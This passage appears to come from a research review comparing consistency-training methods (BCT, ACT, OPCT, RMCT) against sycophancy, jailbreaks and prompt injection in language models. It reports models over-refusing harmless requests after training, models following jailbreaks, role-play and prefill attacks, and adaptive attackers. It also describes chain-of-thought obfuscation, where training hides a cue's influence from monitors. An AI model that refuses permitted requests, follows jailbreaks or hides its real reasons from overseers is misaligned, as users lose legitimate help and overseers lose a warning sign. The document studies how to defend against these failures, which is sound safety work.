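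Comparisons among internal losses are just as sensitive to such choices. When Gautam and colleagues replaced MLPCT's cosine distance on Gemma-3-4B with the squared distance between vectors scaled to length 1, the BRR after training was 36 points instead of 7. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is exactly twice the cosine distance, so the two losses differ only in scale. The squared-distance loss becomes thousands of times smaller when it is averaged over all the vector's entries. The result therefore reflects how strongly each version trained the model and doesn't show which distance is the better measure. Gautam and colleagues attribute the result to lost information about the size of the activations, but cosine distance ignores size too.

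Combining the two best internal methods rarely worked better than using the better one alone. Gautam and colleagues tested this on three models, either alternating the methods during training or applying one after the other.

### Do the methods teach the model the same thing?

ACT and BCT could reduce sycophancy equally but change the model in different ways. Irpan and colleagues tested this by tracking both losses while training Gemma 3 4B with each method. ACT hardly lowered the BCT loss, and BCT moved the clean and wrapped activations further apart even though it made the model less sycophantic. A model can therefore answer clean and wrapped prompts consistently without having similar activations on them.

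The other half of the result is weaker evidence. Part of the BCT loss comes from the natural variety of the model's responses, which no training can remove. A cue may also affect only a few tokens of a long response, such as the final letter, so ACT could correct those tokens and barely change the total loss.

Gautam and colleagues repeated the test on the same model with all four losses. Training with any one of the internal methods also lowered the losses of the other two, while BCT mainly lowered its own. They then measured the *direction* in which each method had moved the model:

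direction = average over prompts of (activation after training − activation before training)

They computed each method's direction at the last token of 300 MMLU prompts with suggested answers and compared the directions by cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction, 0 unrelated and −1 opposite. In the middle of the model, the three internal methods' directions had an average similarity to one another of about 0.75 for attention outputs and 0.79 for MLP outputs. BCT's direction was unrelated to theirs there and partly opposed to them deeper in the model, at −0.22 to −0.45. A model fine-tuned on ordinary instructions shared little with the internal methods, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain their similarity.

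Gautam and colleagues conclude from this and further tests that the internal methods share one pathway through the residual stream, while BCT writes a different direction into the same stream. The claim of a shared pathway has good support, because three losses that measure different things produced similar changes, and adding one method's direction to the original model reproduced much of the others' effect.

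The claim about BCT has a serious weakness because BCT had not worked on the model they examined. On Gemma-3-4B, the BRR on MMLU was 52.0 points before BCT and 52.4 after it. The comparison is therefore between three fixes that worked and one that failed, and the different direction may belong to a model that never learned to resist the cue. Irpan and colleagues' loss curves do not have this problem, because their BCT run on the same model raised sycophancy avoidance by 12 points, but they did not measure directions.

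Two of the causal tests are also weaker evidence than they seem. In one, Gautam and colleagues added a method's direction to the original model, then subtracted the resulting change from the residual stream at a later layer. The effect disappeared for all four methods, but this would happen with almost any change to the model, because later layers receive all their input through the residual stream.

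The other test used cases that the original model got wrong and a model trained to match internal activations (ACT) got right. Copying a single activation from the ACT model into the original corrected 78% of them. The activation came from layer 26, at the last token before the answer. The model has mostly computed its answer by that point, so the test shows that the corrected choice is present there but doesn't show how training produced it.

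The analysis covers one small model, one cue and one trained copy per method. Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't establish a complete causal mechanism. It also leaves out the attention heads that carry a cue to the answer. Gupta and colleagues examined those heads directly and found them still in use after every method, including BCT.

### When there is nothing to match

The choice matters most for failures that do not come from a removable piece of text in the prompt. In a prefill attack, for example, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply. The prompt tokens all come before those words, so their activations are identical in the clean and wrapped versions, and the internal methods have no error to correct. BCT can still train on the words that follow the prefill.

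Matching activations can also fail in long conversations. Gautam and colleagues had a simulated user reject every answer from Gemma-3-27B for 20 turns. On everyday requests, an AI judge found highly distressed language in 62% of the model's final replies. BCT, using calm replies as targets, reduced this to 0%, while ACT, AttCT and MLPCT raised it to between 85% and 90%. The clean prompt contained only the original request, so most of the conversation had no clean activations to match.

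In a post about these experiments, Gautam, Shah and colleagues recommend internal methods when the tokens of the wrapped prompt have clear counterparts in the clean one, and BCT when the failure develops over a response or conversation. Irpan, Turner and colleagues recommend BCT overall in a post about their own experiments. It worked much better against jailbreaks, and it fits into an ordinary fine-tuning pipeline, whereas ACT needs extra infrastructure to read the model's activations.

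## Does consistency training stop jailbreaks without refusing harmless requests?

Training against jailbreaks pairs clean and wrapped prompts, as training against sycophancy does, but the response the model learns to copy is a refusal. The model can fit this data by learning to ignore the jailbreak's framing, or by refusing more often, including when a request is harmless.

### Choosing the training pairs

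Irpan and colleagues took harmful requests from HarmBench, a collection for testing safety training, and put each into several kinds of jailbreak, for example by asking for role-play, adding text before or after the request, or hiding it in a long list of harmless ones. Then they sampled each model's responses to both versions and kept only the pairs in which it refused the plain request but complied with the jailbreak. This left between 830 and 1,330 pairs, depending on how readily each model initially refused.

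The filter excludes harmful requests that the model answers when asked plainly, because BCT would use those answers as targets and make the model consistently unsafe. It also excludes pairs where the model already refuses both versions. The model has little to learn from these pairs, and DPO would train it away from a good response, as may have happened in the sycophancy experiment on Gemini 2.5 Flash. After filtering, every rejected response was harmful.

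The filter also leaves only refusals as training targets. No training example contains a role-play or a long list of requests that should get a normal answer, so the model can fit the data equally well by refusing every prompt framed in these ways or by ignoring the framing. Chua and colleagues avoided a similar problem with suggested answers by choosing the suggested option at random.

### Results on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3 27B

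Irpan and colleagues measured attack success on clearly harmful requests from ClearHarm, to which they applied jailbreaks, and on jailbreak attempts from WildguardTest. They measured over-refusal on XSTest, whose harmless requests sound dangerous (such as how to kill a computer process), and on harmless requests from WildJailbreak that are written like jailbreaks. In the table, "stale data" means fine-tuning on responses from the previous model generation (Gemini 2.0 Flash for Gemini and Gemma 2 for Gemma 3).

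| Model and method | Attack success, ClearHarm | Attack success, WildguardTest | Harmless requests answered, XSTest | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | | | | |
| Before training | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| Stale data | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
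| **Gemma 3 27B** | | | | |
| Before training | 76.4% | 55.5% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| BCT | 11.0% | 18.4% | 93.0% | 89.4% |
| ACT | 56.3% | 38.7% | 94.2% | 100.0% |
| DPO | 5.6% | 14.1% | 86.0% | 76.2% |
| Stale data | 6.1% | 17.4% | 83.3% | 69.9% |

BCT stopped nearly all the attacks on Gemini, but it also made the model refuse about a quarter of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak, up from 2%. Gemini may have partly learned to refuse requests because of their jailbreak framing. If so, its behaviour is still inconsistent, because the framing now makes it refuse harmless requests it would otherwise answer. Gemini also answered fewer of the harmless requests in XSTest, which have no jailbreak framing. This drop was smaller, but it suggests that the model also became somewhat more likely to refuse in general.

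BCT increased refusals of harmless requests much less on Gemma 3 27B than on Gemini. Attack success on ClearHarm fell from 76.4% to 11.0%, while the share of harmless requests answered did not change on XSTest and fell by about 8 points on WildJailbreak. Results were similar on the other Gemma models. Averaged over XSTest and WildJailbreak, BCT lowered the share of harmless requests answered by 3 to 5 points on the four Gemma models and by 18 points on Gemini. The defence was also strongest on Gemini, so part of the difference may come from how much the training changed each model.

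The over-refusal measurements are much less precise than the attack success measurements because they use fewer prompts. XSTest has 86 prompts and WildJailbreak has 105, while the two attack tests have 1,068 and 2,040. Gemini's drop on XSTest is only ten questions, and the 95% intervals before and after BCT overlap slightly. The intervals on WildJailbreak are far apart, so that drop is not due to chance.

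Using a model as the judge adds some uncertainty to these results. Irpan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash decide whether each response was harmful or a refusal. When they checked a sample of difficult cases themselves, they agreed with 91% of its harmfulness ratings but only 79% of its refusal ratings. The judge also did not rate the quality of the answers, so answering harmless requests badly would not lower a model's score.

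The test prompts included both jailbreak types from the training data and unseen ones, and the published scores combine the two. BCT's 2.9% on ClearHarm therefore doesn't measure how well the defence works against a new type of jailbreak.

### How the selection rule affected the trade-off

Irpan and colleagues trained each model at several learning rates and reported the run with the highest score on separate validation sets:

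score = 2SH / (S + H)

S is the share of attacks the model resists, and H is the share of harmless requests it answers. The score is their harmonic mean, which is low whenever either number is low.

Gemini's test results illustrate the rule. Averaged over each pair of tests, the untrained model resisted 42.5% of attacks and answered 93.8% of harmless requests, for a score of 58.5. With BCT, it resisted 94.3% and answered 75.5%, for a score of 83.9. A hypothetical milder run that resisted 78% of attacks and answered 88% of harmless requests would score lower, at 82.7, though some developers would prefer that model. Irpan and colleagues attribute part of Gemini's over-refusal to this rule, since some other BCT settings gave smaller safety gains with less over-refusal.

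Irpan and colleagues also point out that they did nothing to prevent over-refusal. Developers normally add examples of harmless requests that look harmful, with proper answers, and Irpan and colleagues expect that this would solve the problem. This is plausible, because the examples would train the model not to refuse a request just because of how it is framed. Developers could also use consistency training to create such examples, by putting a harmless request in a jailbreak's framing and using the model's answer to the plain request as the target. But Irpan and colleagues did not test any such mixture, so it is unknown how much it would reduce over-refusal or weaken the defence against jailbreaks.

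### Preference optimisation and stale data

DPO defended Gemini against jailbreaks about as well as BCT did. Over-refusal was also similar overall, though DPO scored better on XSTest and worse on WildJailbreak. On Gemma 3 27B, DPO stopped more attacks than BCT, but the model answered harmless requests 10 percentage points less often on average. DPO may push the model further toward refusal because it also trains the model away from complying, although a different learning rate might have made the effect milder.

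Training on stale responses, taken from an older model, had opposite effects on over-refusal in the two models. Gemini trained on responses from Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 87.5% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, compared with 73.1% after BCT, but it resisted fewer attacks. Gemma 3 27B trained on Gemma 2's responses answered 69.9%, compared with 89.4% after BCT. These results don't support a general claim that fresh responses reduce over-refusal. Irpan and colleagues suggest that the older models may have been too recent for their responses to do much damage.

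### Is ACT free of over-refusal?

In their post about the experiments, Irpan and colleagues write that ACT had "virtually no negative impact on benign refusals". Their data on the four Gemma models support this. After ACT, XSTest scores stayed the same or rose by one question, and WildJailbreak scores changed by at most 3 points.

It is doubtful that ACT stops jailbreaks on Gemini without making it refuse harmless requests. ACT lowered the XSTest score from 89.5% to 81.4%, or from 77 of 86 questions to 70, while BCT lowered it to 67 questions. The confidence intervals before and after ACT overlap, so the drop may be chance, but 86 questions are too few to rule out a real effect. ACT's drop was more than two thirds as large as BCT's, and about half of the ClearHarm attacks still worked after ACT. ACT did clearly better than BCT on WildJailbreak, where its score fell by only 3 points.

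A method can also cause little over-refusal because it barely changes the model's behaviour. This may explain the results on Gemma 3, where ACT lowered attack success on ClearHarm by only 16 to 20 points. It doesn't explain the results on Gemma 2 27B, where ACT cut attack success from 71.3% to 13.5% and the model answered slightly more harmless requests than before. Irpan and colleagues speculate that ACT teaches a model to recognise fewer unsafe prompts than BCT does, but with fewer mistakes.

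Gemini usually refused outright after BCT. After ACT, it explained its refusals more, and it more often stayed in the role the jailbreak assigned while withholding the dangerous details.

Training Gemini with both losses at once worked much like BCT alone, without ACT's lower over-refusal. Average attack success was 6.6% and the model answered 75.7% of harmless requests, compared with 5.7% and 75.5% for BCT alone. Irpan and colleagues suspect that BCT's much larger gradients outweighed ACT's. They reused the best settings for each method and did not tune the balance between the two losses, so this is a weak test of the combination.

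Another group, Gautam and colleagues, did not reproduce BCT's success on Gemma 3 27B. When they trained the model with BCT on jailbreaks, attack success on ClearHarm was 49% before training and 51% after. Their low learning rates may be partly responsible, but the training had some effect, since it cut the BRR ratio for suggested answers to 0.42. The BCT run that had removed the model's distress in long conversations raised attack success to 87%. They attribute this increase to the model having learned to keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to a jailbreak.

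### Attackers that adapt to the defence

Testing on a fixed set of jailbreaks can overstate a defence's strength, because real attackers change their prompts when the first ones fail. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) tested ACT and BCT against attacks that adapt in this way, on five open models that reason before answering.

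They trained each model on about 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, each paired with a rewritten version that got past the undefended model. They also used 100 harmless instructions, which entered the training through a second term in the loss:

total loss = loss on jailbreak pairs + λ × loss on harmless prompts

For the harmless term, both prompts in the pair are the same ordinary request, so the term penalises the model for drifting from its original behaviour. In the jailbreak experiments, λ was 1, so the two terms had equal weight. Shah and colleagues report that the harmless term helped preserve general performance, especially with BCT.

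For the adaptive test, they used reinforcement learning to train a separate language model to attack each defended model. The attacker could see the target's earlier replies and had 40 attempts at each request. A request counted as broken if any attempt succeeded. The table shows attack success in both tests.

| Model | Fixed attacks: before | ACT | BCT | Adaptive attacks: before | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
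| Qwen3-1.7B | 63% | 2% | 51% | 100% | 14% | 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 0% | 18% | 100% | 0% | 30% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 74% | 11% | 14% | 88% | 33% | 57% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30% | 1% | 0% | 97% | 0% | 15% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12% | 5% | 0% | 94% | 1% | 1% |

ACT protected four models better than BCT against adaptive attackers, and the two methods were equal on GPT-OSS-20B. For fixed attacks, Shah and colleagues describe the success rate as uniformly lower with ACT, but in their own results BCT did better on Phi-4-reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B.

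The adaptive-attack figures probably understate what a capable attacker could do. After BCT, 51% of the fixed attacks, each a single prompt, succeeded against Qwen3-1.7B, but the adaptive attacker succeeded on only 36% of requests with 40 attempts at each. A strong attacker should do at least as well as a fixed list of prompts, so this one missed some weaknesses. Shah and colleagues also did not test attackers who can use the model's gradients to design their prompts.

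ACT's advantage here is the reverse of what Irpan and colleagues found, and several differences in training could explain it. BCT trained the models to reproduce long chains of thought from only about 100 examples. ACT ran for up to 70 passes over the data, compared with 4 to 6 for most BCT runs, and lowered MMLU scores more. ACT may therefore have changed these models more than BCT did.

### Why a few tokens were enough

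The rewritten requests shared no wording with the originals, so ACT could match activations only on the roughly six fixed formatting tokens that end the user's message and begin the model's reply. ACT had worked poorly with so few tokens to match on prompts that suggested an answer. Refusal may be easier to control from these tokens because the choice is only whether to help, not which of several options is right.

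Shah and colleagues found some support for this by measuring how ACT shifted the activations at these tokens. On Qwen3-8B, adding a strong version of the average shift to the original model made it refuse every jailbreak. Subtracting the same shift from the ACT model cut its refusals from about 96% to 1%. The effect was just as strong on Qwen3-1.7B but only partial on the other three models.

The position may also explain why the ACT models resisted tampering with their reasoning. Shah and colleagues gave the defended models a jailbreak along with a chain of thought, written by the undefended model, containing a decision to comply. The ACT models still refused at least 98% of the time, while BCT models complied on most of the five. ACT can't be trained on prefill attacks directly, but training it on jailbreaks that changed the prompt also protected the models against the prefilled reasoning.

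### What remains unknown about over-refusal

Shah and colleagues did not test the models they trained against jailbreaks for over-refusal. They measured accuracy on MMLU, but few exam questions look dangerous enough to be refused by mistake. The 100 harmless training prompts were also ordinary instructions rather than borderline requests, so the experiment doesn't test the remedy that Irpan and colleagues proposed. Qwen3-8B had an attack success rate of 0%, but that is a good result only if the model still answers harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks.

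The experiments with the added shift give some reason for concern about over-refusal. At the strength that made Qwen3-8B refuse every jailbreak, it also refused 21% of harmless prompts. At half that strength, it refused no harmless prompts, but only 61% of jailbreaks. On Qwen3-1.7B, the strength that stopped 99% of jailbreaks also made the model refuse 56% of harmless prompts. These figures don't measure over-refusal after ACT, because the researchers added the same shift to every prompt, whereas a trained model can respond differently to harmful and harmless ones.

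Prompt injection tests usefulness more directly, because the model should ignore instructions that an attacker has hidden in the text it is processing and still finish the user's task. A model that refuses everything therefore fails. In separate runs, Shah and colleagues trained the same five models on 500 injection pairs and 500 harmless ones. Both methods brought the success rate of fixed injections to 7% or less on three of the models. Adaptive attackers still succeeded on between 37% and 96% of test examples after ACT. BCT protected Phi-4-reasoning slightly better than ACT, but after BCT the model's accuracy on a set of ordinary tasks without injections fell from 70% to 7%.

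There is also direct evidence that BCT causes over-refusal in models other than Gemini. Han and colleagues found that BCT made gpt-oss-20b refuse significantly more harmless requests than on-policy consistency training (OPCT) did, which trains the model on its own current responses. The two methods protected gpt-oss-20b about equally well, but OPCT protected two Qwen3 models better against adaptive attackers.

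## Does it help if the model practises on its own current responses?

BCT samples its target responses from the original model before training starts and never updates them. The model therefore practises on text that it might not write when a cue is present. In May 2026, Han and colleagues introduced on-policy consistency training (OPCT), where *on-policy* means that the training responses come from the model's current parameters. The model answers the wrapped prompt, and OPCT then corrects that answer token by token.

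### What fixed targets leave out

BCT trains the model to continue clean responses, which never discuss the cue or start arguing for the cued answer. In use, the model continues its own text instead. If its reasoning opens with a remark about what the user believes, no training example shows how to continue.

Han and colleagues give one hand-picked example, in which Qwen3-8B was asked what increases the risk of lung cancer and told that a leading expert favoured saturated fat. After BCT, the model's reasoning correctly identified high-dose beta-carotene supplements, but switched to the expert's answer after it began to discuss the expert. After OPCT, the model answered beta-carotene.

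Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, an AI company's guide to the technique behind OPCT, compares training on fixed targets to learning chess by watching a grandmaster. A beginner rarely reaches the grandmaster's positions, and each early mistake leads further from anything the beginner has studied. The guide also warns that a model can copy another model's style and confidence without its accuracy. Han and colleagues similarly suspect that a model trained with BCT memorises the surface form of its training responses. The mismatch between the training responses and what the model would write itself should be milder in BCT than in most training on another model's text, because BCT's targets come from the same model.

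### How OPCT scores a response

OPCT uses two copies of the model. The *student* is the copy in training, and the *teacher* is a frozen copy of the original. Training repeats four steps:

1. The student reads the wrapped prompt and writes one or more responses.
2. The teacher reads the clean prompt followed by the student's response. It writes nothing, but computes how probable it would have found each token.
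3. The training program calculates a penalty for each token from the two probabilities.
4. An update makes tokens with a positive penalty less probable and tokens with a negative penalty more probable.

The penalty is

penalty = log P_θ(token | wrapped prompt, response so far) − log P₀(token | clean prompt, response so far)

where P_θ is the student and P₀ the teacher. Suppose a cue favors B, and the student writes B with a probability of 0.6, while the teacher gives B only 0.1. The penalty is log 0.6 − log 0.1 = log 6, or about 1.79, so the update makes B less probable. If C is the only other option, the student gives it 0.4 and the teacher 0.9. When the student happens to write C, the penalty is log(0.4/0.9), about −0.81, and the update makes C more probable.

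Weighting the two penalties by how often the student writes each token gives 0.6 × 1.79 − 0.4 × 0.81 ≈ 0.75. This average is the *reverse KL divergence*. For whole responses it is

KL(P_θ(· | wrapped) ‖ P₀(· | clean))

BCT minimises the divergence between the same two distributions in the opposite order. Both methods would produce the same behaviour if the student matched the teacher perfectly, but they differ when it doesn't. BCT's divergence is high when the student rarely writes something that the teacher often would, while the reverse divergence is high when the student often writes something that the teacher rarely would.

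For example, if a teacher answers C 70% of the time and each of three other options 10% of the time, a student that always answers C has a reverse KL divergence of log(1/0.7), about 0.36, but BCT's divergence is infinite because the student never gives the other three answers. Thinking Machines Lab counts reverse KL's tendency to settle on one behaviour as an advantage. However, Jin, Min and colleagues found in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* that reverse KL makes responses less varied and gives unstable training signals when the teacher is uncertain.

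### Sycophancy on three models

Han and colleagues trained three open models on multiple-choice questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. With BCT, the models learned from one fixed response per question, while with OPCT they sampled four new responses to each wrapped prompt. The researchers tested the models on 2,000 questions with new wordings of the suggestion. The table gives the share of wrapped prompts on which each model chose the suggested wrong answer, and the biased reasoning rate (BRR) in percentage points.

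| Model | Suggested answer chosen: before | BCT | OPCT | BRR: before | BCT | OPCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.5% | 12.9% | 8.6% | 10.3 | 6.6 | 2.5 |
| Nemotron-30B | 18.8% | 12.0% | 8.9% | 13.3 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 10.9% | 8.7% | 6.7% | 5.6 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| Average | 15.4% | 11.2% | 8.1% | 9.7 | 5.5 | 2.4 |

OPCT nearly halved the average rate of sycophantic answers. This understates its effect, because the models chose the same wrong options on about 5.7% of clean prompts. The BRR, which excludes those errors, fell by 74–79% with OPCT and by 36–50% with BCT. The reductions given in the paper's results section are larger (76–85% and 36–72%), but they don't match its table. Accuracy on clean prompts barely changed.

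OPCT's advantage over BCT was smaller on a more direct measure of consistency, the share of questions on which the model gave the same answer with and without the suggestion. Nemotron-30B chose the suggested answer less often after OPCT than after BCT, but its consistency was almost the same, at 86.7% and 86.0% respectively.

The experiment also tested only one cue, an answer suggested by the user, so it is unknown whether OPCT protects better than BCT against others, such as misleading examples or planted answers. Every suggestion in the training data was wrong, so under either method the models could have partly learned to avoid whatever the user suggests.

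### Jailbreaks that adapt to the defence

For jailbreaks, Han and colleagues trained models on harmful requests rewritten as role-play or invented scenarios, and tested them on about 100 new requests in the same style. They then used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each defended model. Each attacker practised on 15 requests and had up to 40 attempts at each of 83 others. The table gives attack success rates.

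| Model | Fixed attacks: before | BCT | OPCT | Adaptive attacks: before | BCT | OPCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 31.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 95% | 16.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.8% | 4.1% | 0.0% | 100% | 12.0% | 1.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 36.2% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 94% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On the fixed attacks, BCT and OPCT differ by no more than the margin of error. The adaptive attacker found weaknesses that the fixed attacks had not exposed, most clearly on Qwen3-4B, where BCT had stopped every fixed attack.

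The paper gives conflicting average success rates for adaptive attacks on BCT models. Its abstract implies 13%, and its results section states 5%. The rates in its appendix correspond to 14, 10 and 0 successes out of 83, which average 9.6%.

The 9.6% average makes BCT look better than it was because it includes the zero on gpt-oss-20b. BCT had damaged that model so badly that it could no longer solve most mathematics problems, and it may also have been unable to write a convincing harmful answer. On the two Qwen models, BCT averaged about 14%, compared with 0.6% for OPCT.

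The near-zero rates for OPCT are also uncertain. Han and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train one attacker per defended model, which works poorly when the attacker almost never succeeds, because it has little to learn from. A stronger attacker, or one using another style of jailbreak, might succeed more often. ACT reached similarly low rates on two of these models in Shah and colleagues' experiments, but nobody has compared OPCT and ACT in the same experiment.

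### Facts that only the teacher sees

Han and colleagues also used OPCT to train models to mention safety risks without a reminder. The teacher's prompt contained an extra fact, such as that children under two should not eat whole cherry tomatoes, while the student saw only the user's question. When tested on facts from subject areas absent from the training data, OPCT did better than fixed targets on two of three models and about equally well on the third. The test counted refusals as successes, and Llama-3.1-8B became more likely to refuse related harmless questions, though the other two models did not.

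### Are the current responses what helps?

OPCT differs from BCT in more than the source of its responses. In jailbreak training on Qwen3-4B, for example, BCT went through the data 5 times with one target per prompt. OPCT went through it 18 times and sampled eight responses per prompt each time, for a total of 144 per prompt. It also used a tenth of BCT's learning rate. The extra practice could explain part of the difference in results. For sycophancy, both methods went through the data once, but BCT's result may depend on its learning rate, as it did in Gupta and colleagues' experiments.

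Other experiments provide better evidence that the source of the responses matters. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained five reasoning models to refuse harmful requests. The teacher was a frozen copy of the model with additional safety instructions. With the same collection of prompts, training on the student's current responses beat training on fixed responses from the same model by an average of 4.0 points on a combined score for harmful answers and over-refusal, and by 3.0 points on reasoning tests. But the researchers chose their teacher's instructions from 30 candidates, so better instructions may have contributed to the gain.

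The benefit was less consistent against jailbreaks. Training on current responses protected all five models against prefill attacks better than training on fixed responses did, but it did worse on three of the five, including Qwen3-8B, against an attacker that repeatedly revised its prompts. OPCT's large advantage against adaptive attackers may therefore not carry over to other training set-ups.

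*Dense, on-policy, or both?* (2026), a small experiment by the AI infrastructure company Baseten, comes closer to isolating the effect of who writes the responses. It trained Qwen3-4B with a teacher copy that had been given a list of principles, and varied only whether the student or the teacher wrote the responses. Training on the student's own responses made it better at rejecting nonsensical questions, while training on the teacher's made no difference, though the test had only 50 questions. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) also reports that training on the teacher's responses worked substantially worse than training on the student's.

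It is unclear how much the teacher contributes. In *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, Ding and Zhang (2026) found that removing unreliable teacher scores hardly affected the result, and they conclude that this kind of training works largely by suppressing tokens to which the student already gives a low probability. This probably doesn't fully explain OPCT, because a cue often makes the wrong answer probable. In the worked example above, the student gave B a probability of 0.6, and only the comparison with the clean prompt showed that this was too high.

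### When the student has already gone wrong

The teacher is given the clean prompt and everything the student has written so far. If the student's reasoning has already led to B, then B is the likely next token, even for a teacher that would never have produced that reasoning. Thinking Machines Lab shows this with a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan. The teacher gave low probabilities to the phrases that led the student to the wrong answer, but did not penalise the answer itself. The correction has to come earlier, where the reasoning first starts to follow the cue.

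Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting or Continuing?*, found that training a model on its own responses can be counterproductive. When they trained a small model only on mathematics problems it often failed, accuracy fell in all eight of the set-ups they counted, even as the student's token probabilities moved closer to the teacher's. The same procedure raised a weaker model's accuracy by 4.6 points on easier problems. Their main test had only 30 problems, so the size of the losses is uncertain. They also used a larger model as the teacher and did not study cues, but the risk applies to OPCT whenever a cue corrupts the reasoning early on.

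In the sycophancy runs, Han and colleagues added a share of the penalties on later tokens to each token's own penalty. The share shrinks by 10% for each token of distance. Only about 12% of a penalty remains 20 tokens back, so a penalty on the final answer has little effect on the start of a long argument.

Training against jailbreaks has a similar problem. Once the student has begun to comply, the teacher's input contains a harmful request and the start of a harmful answer, much as in a prefill attack, and the teacher may assign high probability to the rest of that answer. But refusal usually depends on the first few words. Fu and colleagues found that their teacher and the untrained model differed most over the first ten tokens of a response, so the student can receive useful corrections before it has written much.

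### Costs and missing comparisons

OPCT is slower than BCT because the student has to write new responses throughout training and the teacher has to score them. For sycophancy, an OPCT run took about 16 hours and cost $17, while a BCT run took about 25 minutes and cost $1.50, including the generation of its targets. Both runs are cheap at this model size, but the difference would matter more for a frontier model with long chains of thought.

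Han and colleagues compared OPCT only with training on fixed responses, not with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Irpan and colleagues had tested. Comparing OPCT with DPO would help explain OPCT's advantage. Both train the model away from its bad responses to wrapped prompts, but standard DPO collects those responses once, whereas OPCT keeps sampling new ones. If DPO did as well as OPCT, the benefit would come mostly from learning what not to write, and the compute-intensive resampling might be unnecessary.

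OPCT also depends on the teacher responding well to the clean prompt. It adds no knowledge, and Han and colleagues note that its training signal degrades when no version of the prompt gets a correct response from the original model.

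## Does the model stop following the cue or only stop mentioning it?

A response written for the clean prompt never mentions the cue, so training on it also teaches the model to leave the cue out of its reasoning. BCT makes a response such as "The user favours B, but the dates point to C" less probable, even though that response does not follow the cue. OPCT should have a similar effect, because a teacher whose prompt lacks the cue will assign low probability to words about the user's opinion.

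Developers read the chain of thought, or have another model read it, partly to catch improper influences on an answer. If training removes mentions of the cue but the cue still changes some answers, the reader loses a warning sign. Imran and colleagues call this *obfuscation*. Suppose a cue changes 40 of a model's 100 answers and the reasoning mentions it in 30 of those, leaving 10 without a warning. After training, the cue changes only 20 answers, but the reasoning mentions it in just 4. The model is less biased, yet the number of changed answers without a warning has risen from 10 to 16.

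### Why GPT-3.5-Turbo had little to lose

The first BCT experiment could hardly have detected this problem, because the original model rarely mentioned the cues it followed. Chua and colleagues read 1,040 responses that followed a cue and found that the reasoning mentioned only two of the cues. Responses that followed a suggested answer mentioned it 4% of the time in the original model, 4% in the self-training control and 0% after BCT. For wrong arguments, the figures were 4%, 14% and 6%.

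If the 1,040 responses were spread evenly over the three models and nine cues, each combination had about 39, and 4% of those is one or two responses. The fall from 4% to 0% is therefore too small to count as evidence of obfuscation. Newer reasoning models acknowledge hints much more often, so their acknowledgment rate could fall further.

One remedy is to fine-tune models to acknowledge when a cue influences them, as Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) did in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Imran and colleagues instead looked for a form of consistency training that leaves the reasoning alone.

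### Matching rates instead of responses

Their method, *rate matching consistency training* (RMCT), dates from June 2026. It uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a formula gives each one a reward, and training makes responses with higher rewards more probable. For each question, RMCT takes four steps:

1. Sample 128 responses to the wrapped prompt and 128 to the clean prompt.
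2. Set T to 1 for each response that gives the cued answer and to 0 for every other response.
3. Calculate the share of responses with T = 1 on the wrapped prompt (p_x) and on the clean prompt (p_ref).
4. Give each response to the wrapped prompt the reward below, and update the model.

reward = −(p_x − p_ref)(T − p_x)

Suppose the model gives the cued answer on 40% of wrapped samples and 5% of clean ones. A response that follows the cue scores −(0.40 − 0.05)(1 − 0.40) = −0.21, and one that does not follow it scores −(0.40 − 0.05)(0 − 0.40) = +0.14. The average over all responses is zero, so the update moves probability from responses that follow the cue to those that do not.

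The formula comes from minimising half the squared gap between the two rates, ½(p_x − p_ref)². Its slope is the gap times the slope of p_x. Since p_x rises when a cue-following response becomes more probable and falls when a resisting one does, the factor T − p_x gives each response's contribution to the slope of p_x the right sign and size.

The rewards shrink as the gap closes and change sign if the model overshoots. If the model gave the cued answer on 2% of wrapped samples and 5% of clean ones, the reward for following the cue would be about +0.03. RMCT therefore doesn't teach a model to avoid whatever the user suggests, which training could otherwise do when every cue names a wrong answer.

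The large number of samples keeps the estimated rates accurate. With 128 samples, a rate of 40% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. With 8 samples, the error would be about 17 points, and many updates would reflect noise.

Two responses with the same final answer get the same reward, whether or not they mention the cue. This removes the direct pressure against mentioning the cue, but indirect pressure can remain. If nearly every response that mentions the cue also follows it, penalising responses that follow the cue will make mentions rarer too.

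RMCT also doesn't need a clean prompt, because the target can be the average rate over several versions of a prompt. Suppose a model judging two essays prefers essay A 80% of the time when it comes first and 30% when it comes second. RMCT could move both rates toward 55%, whereas BCT has no clean version to copy. Imran and colleagues have not tested this use, as all their experiments used the clean prompt as the reference.

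### Equal rates with bad answers

A model can also reduce the gap between the two rates to zero without learning anything useful. If it answers D to every question, it gives the cued letter equally often with and without the cue.

When Gupta and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B with RMCT, the model collapsed into giving the same answer every time at every learning rate they first tried. The version they eventually used still answered D on 54% of clean prompts.

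RMCT has an optional second reward, called an *anchor*, that holds the rates on the clean prompt near their starting values. When Gupta and colleagues added it in an exploratory run, the model's most common letter made up only 30% of its answers on the clean prompt. Training still reduced the share of correct answers overturned by the suggested answer, from 49% to 14%.

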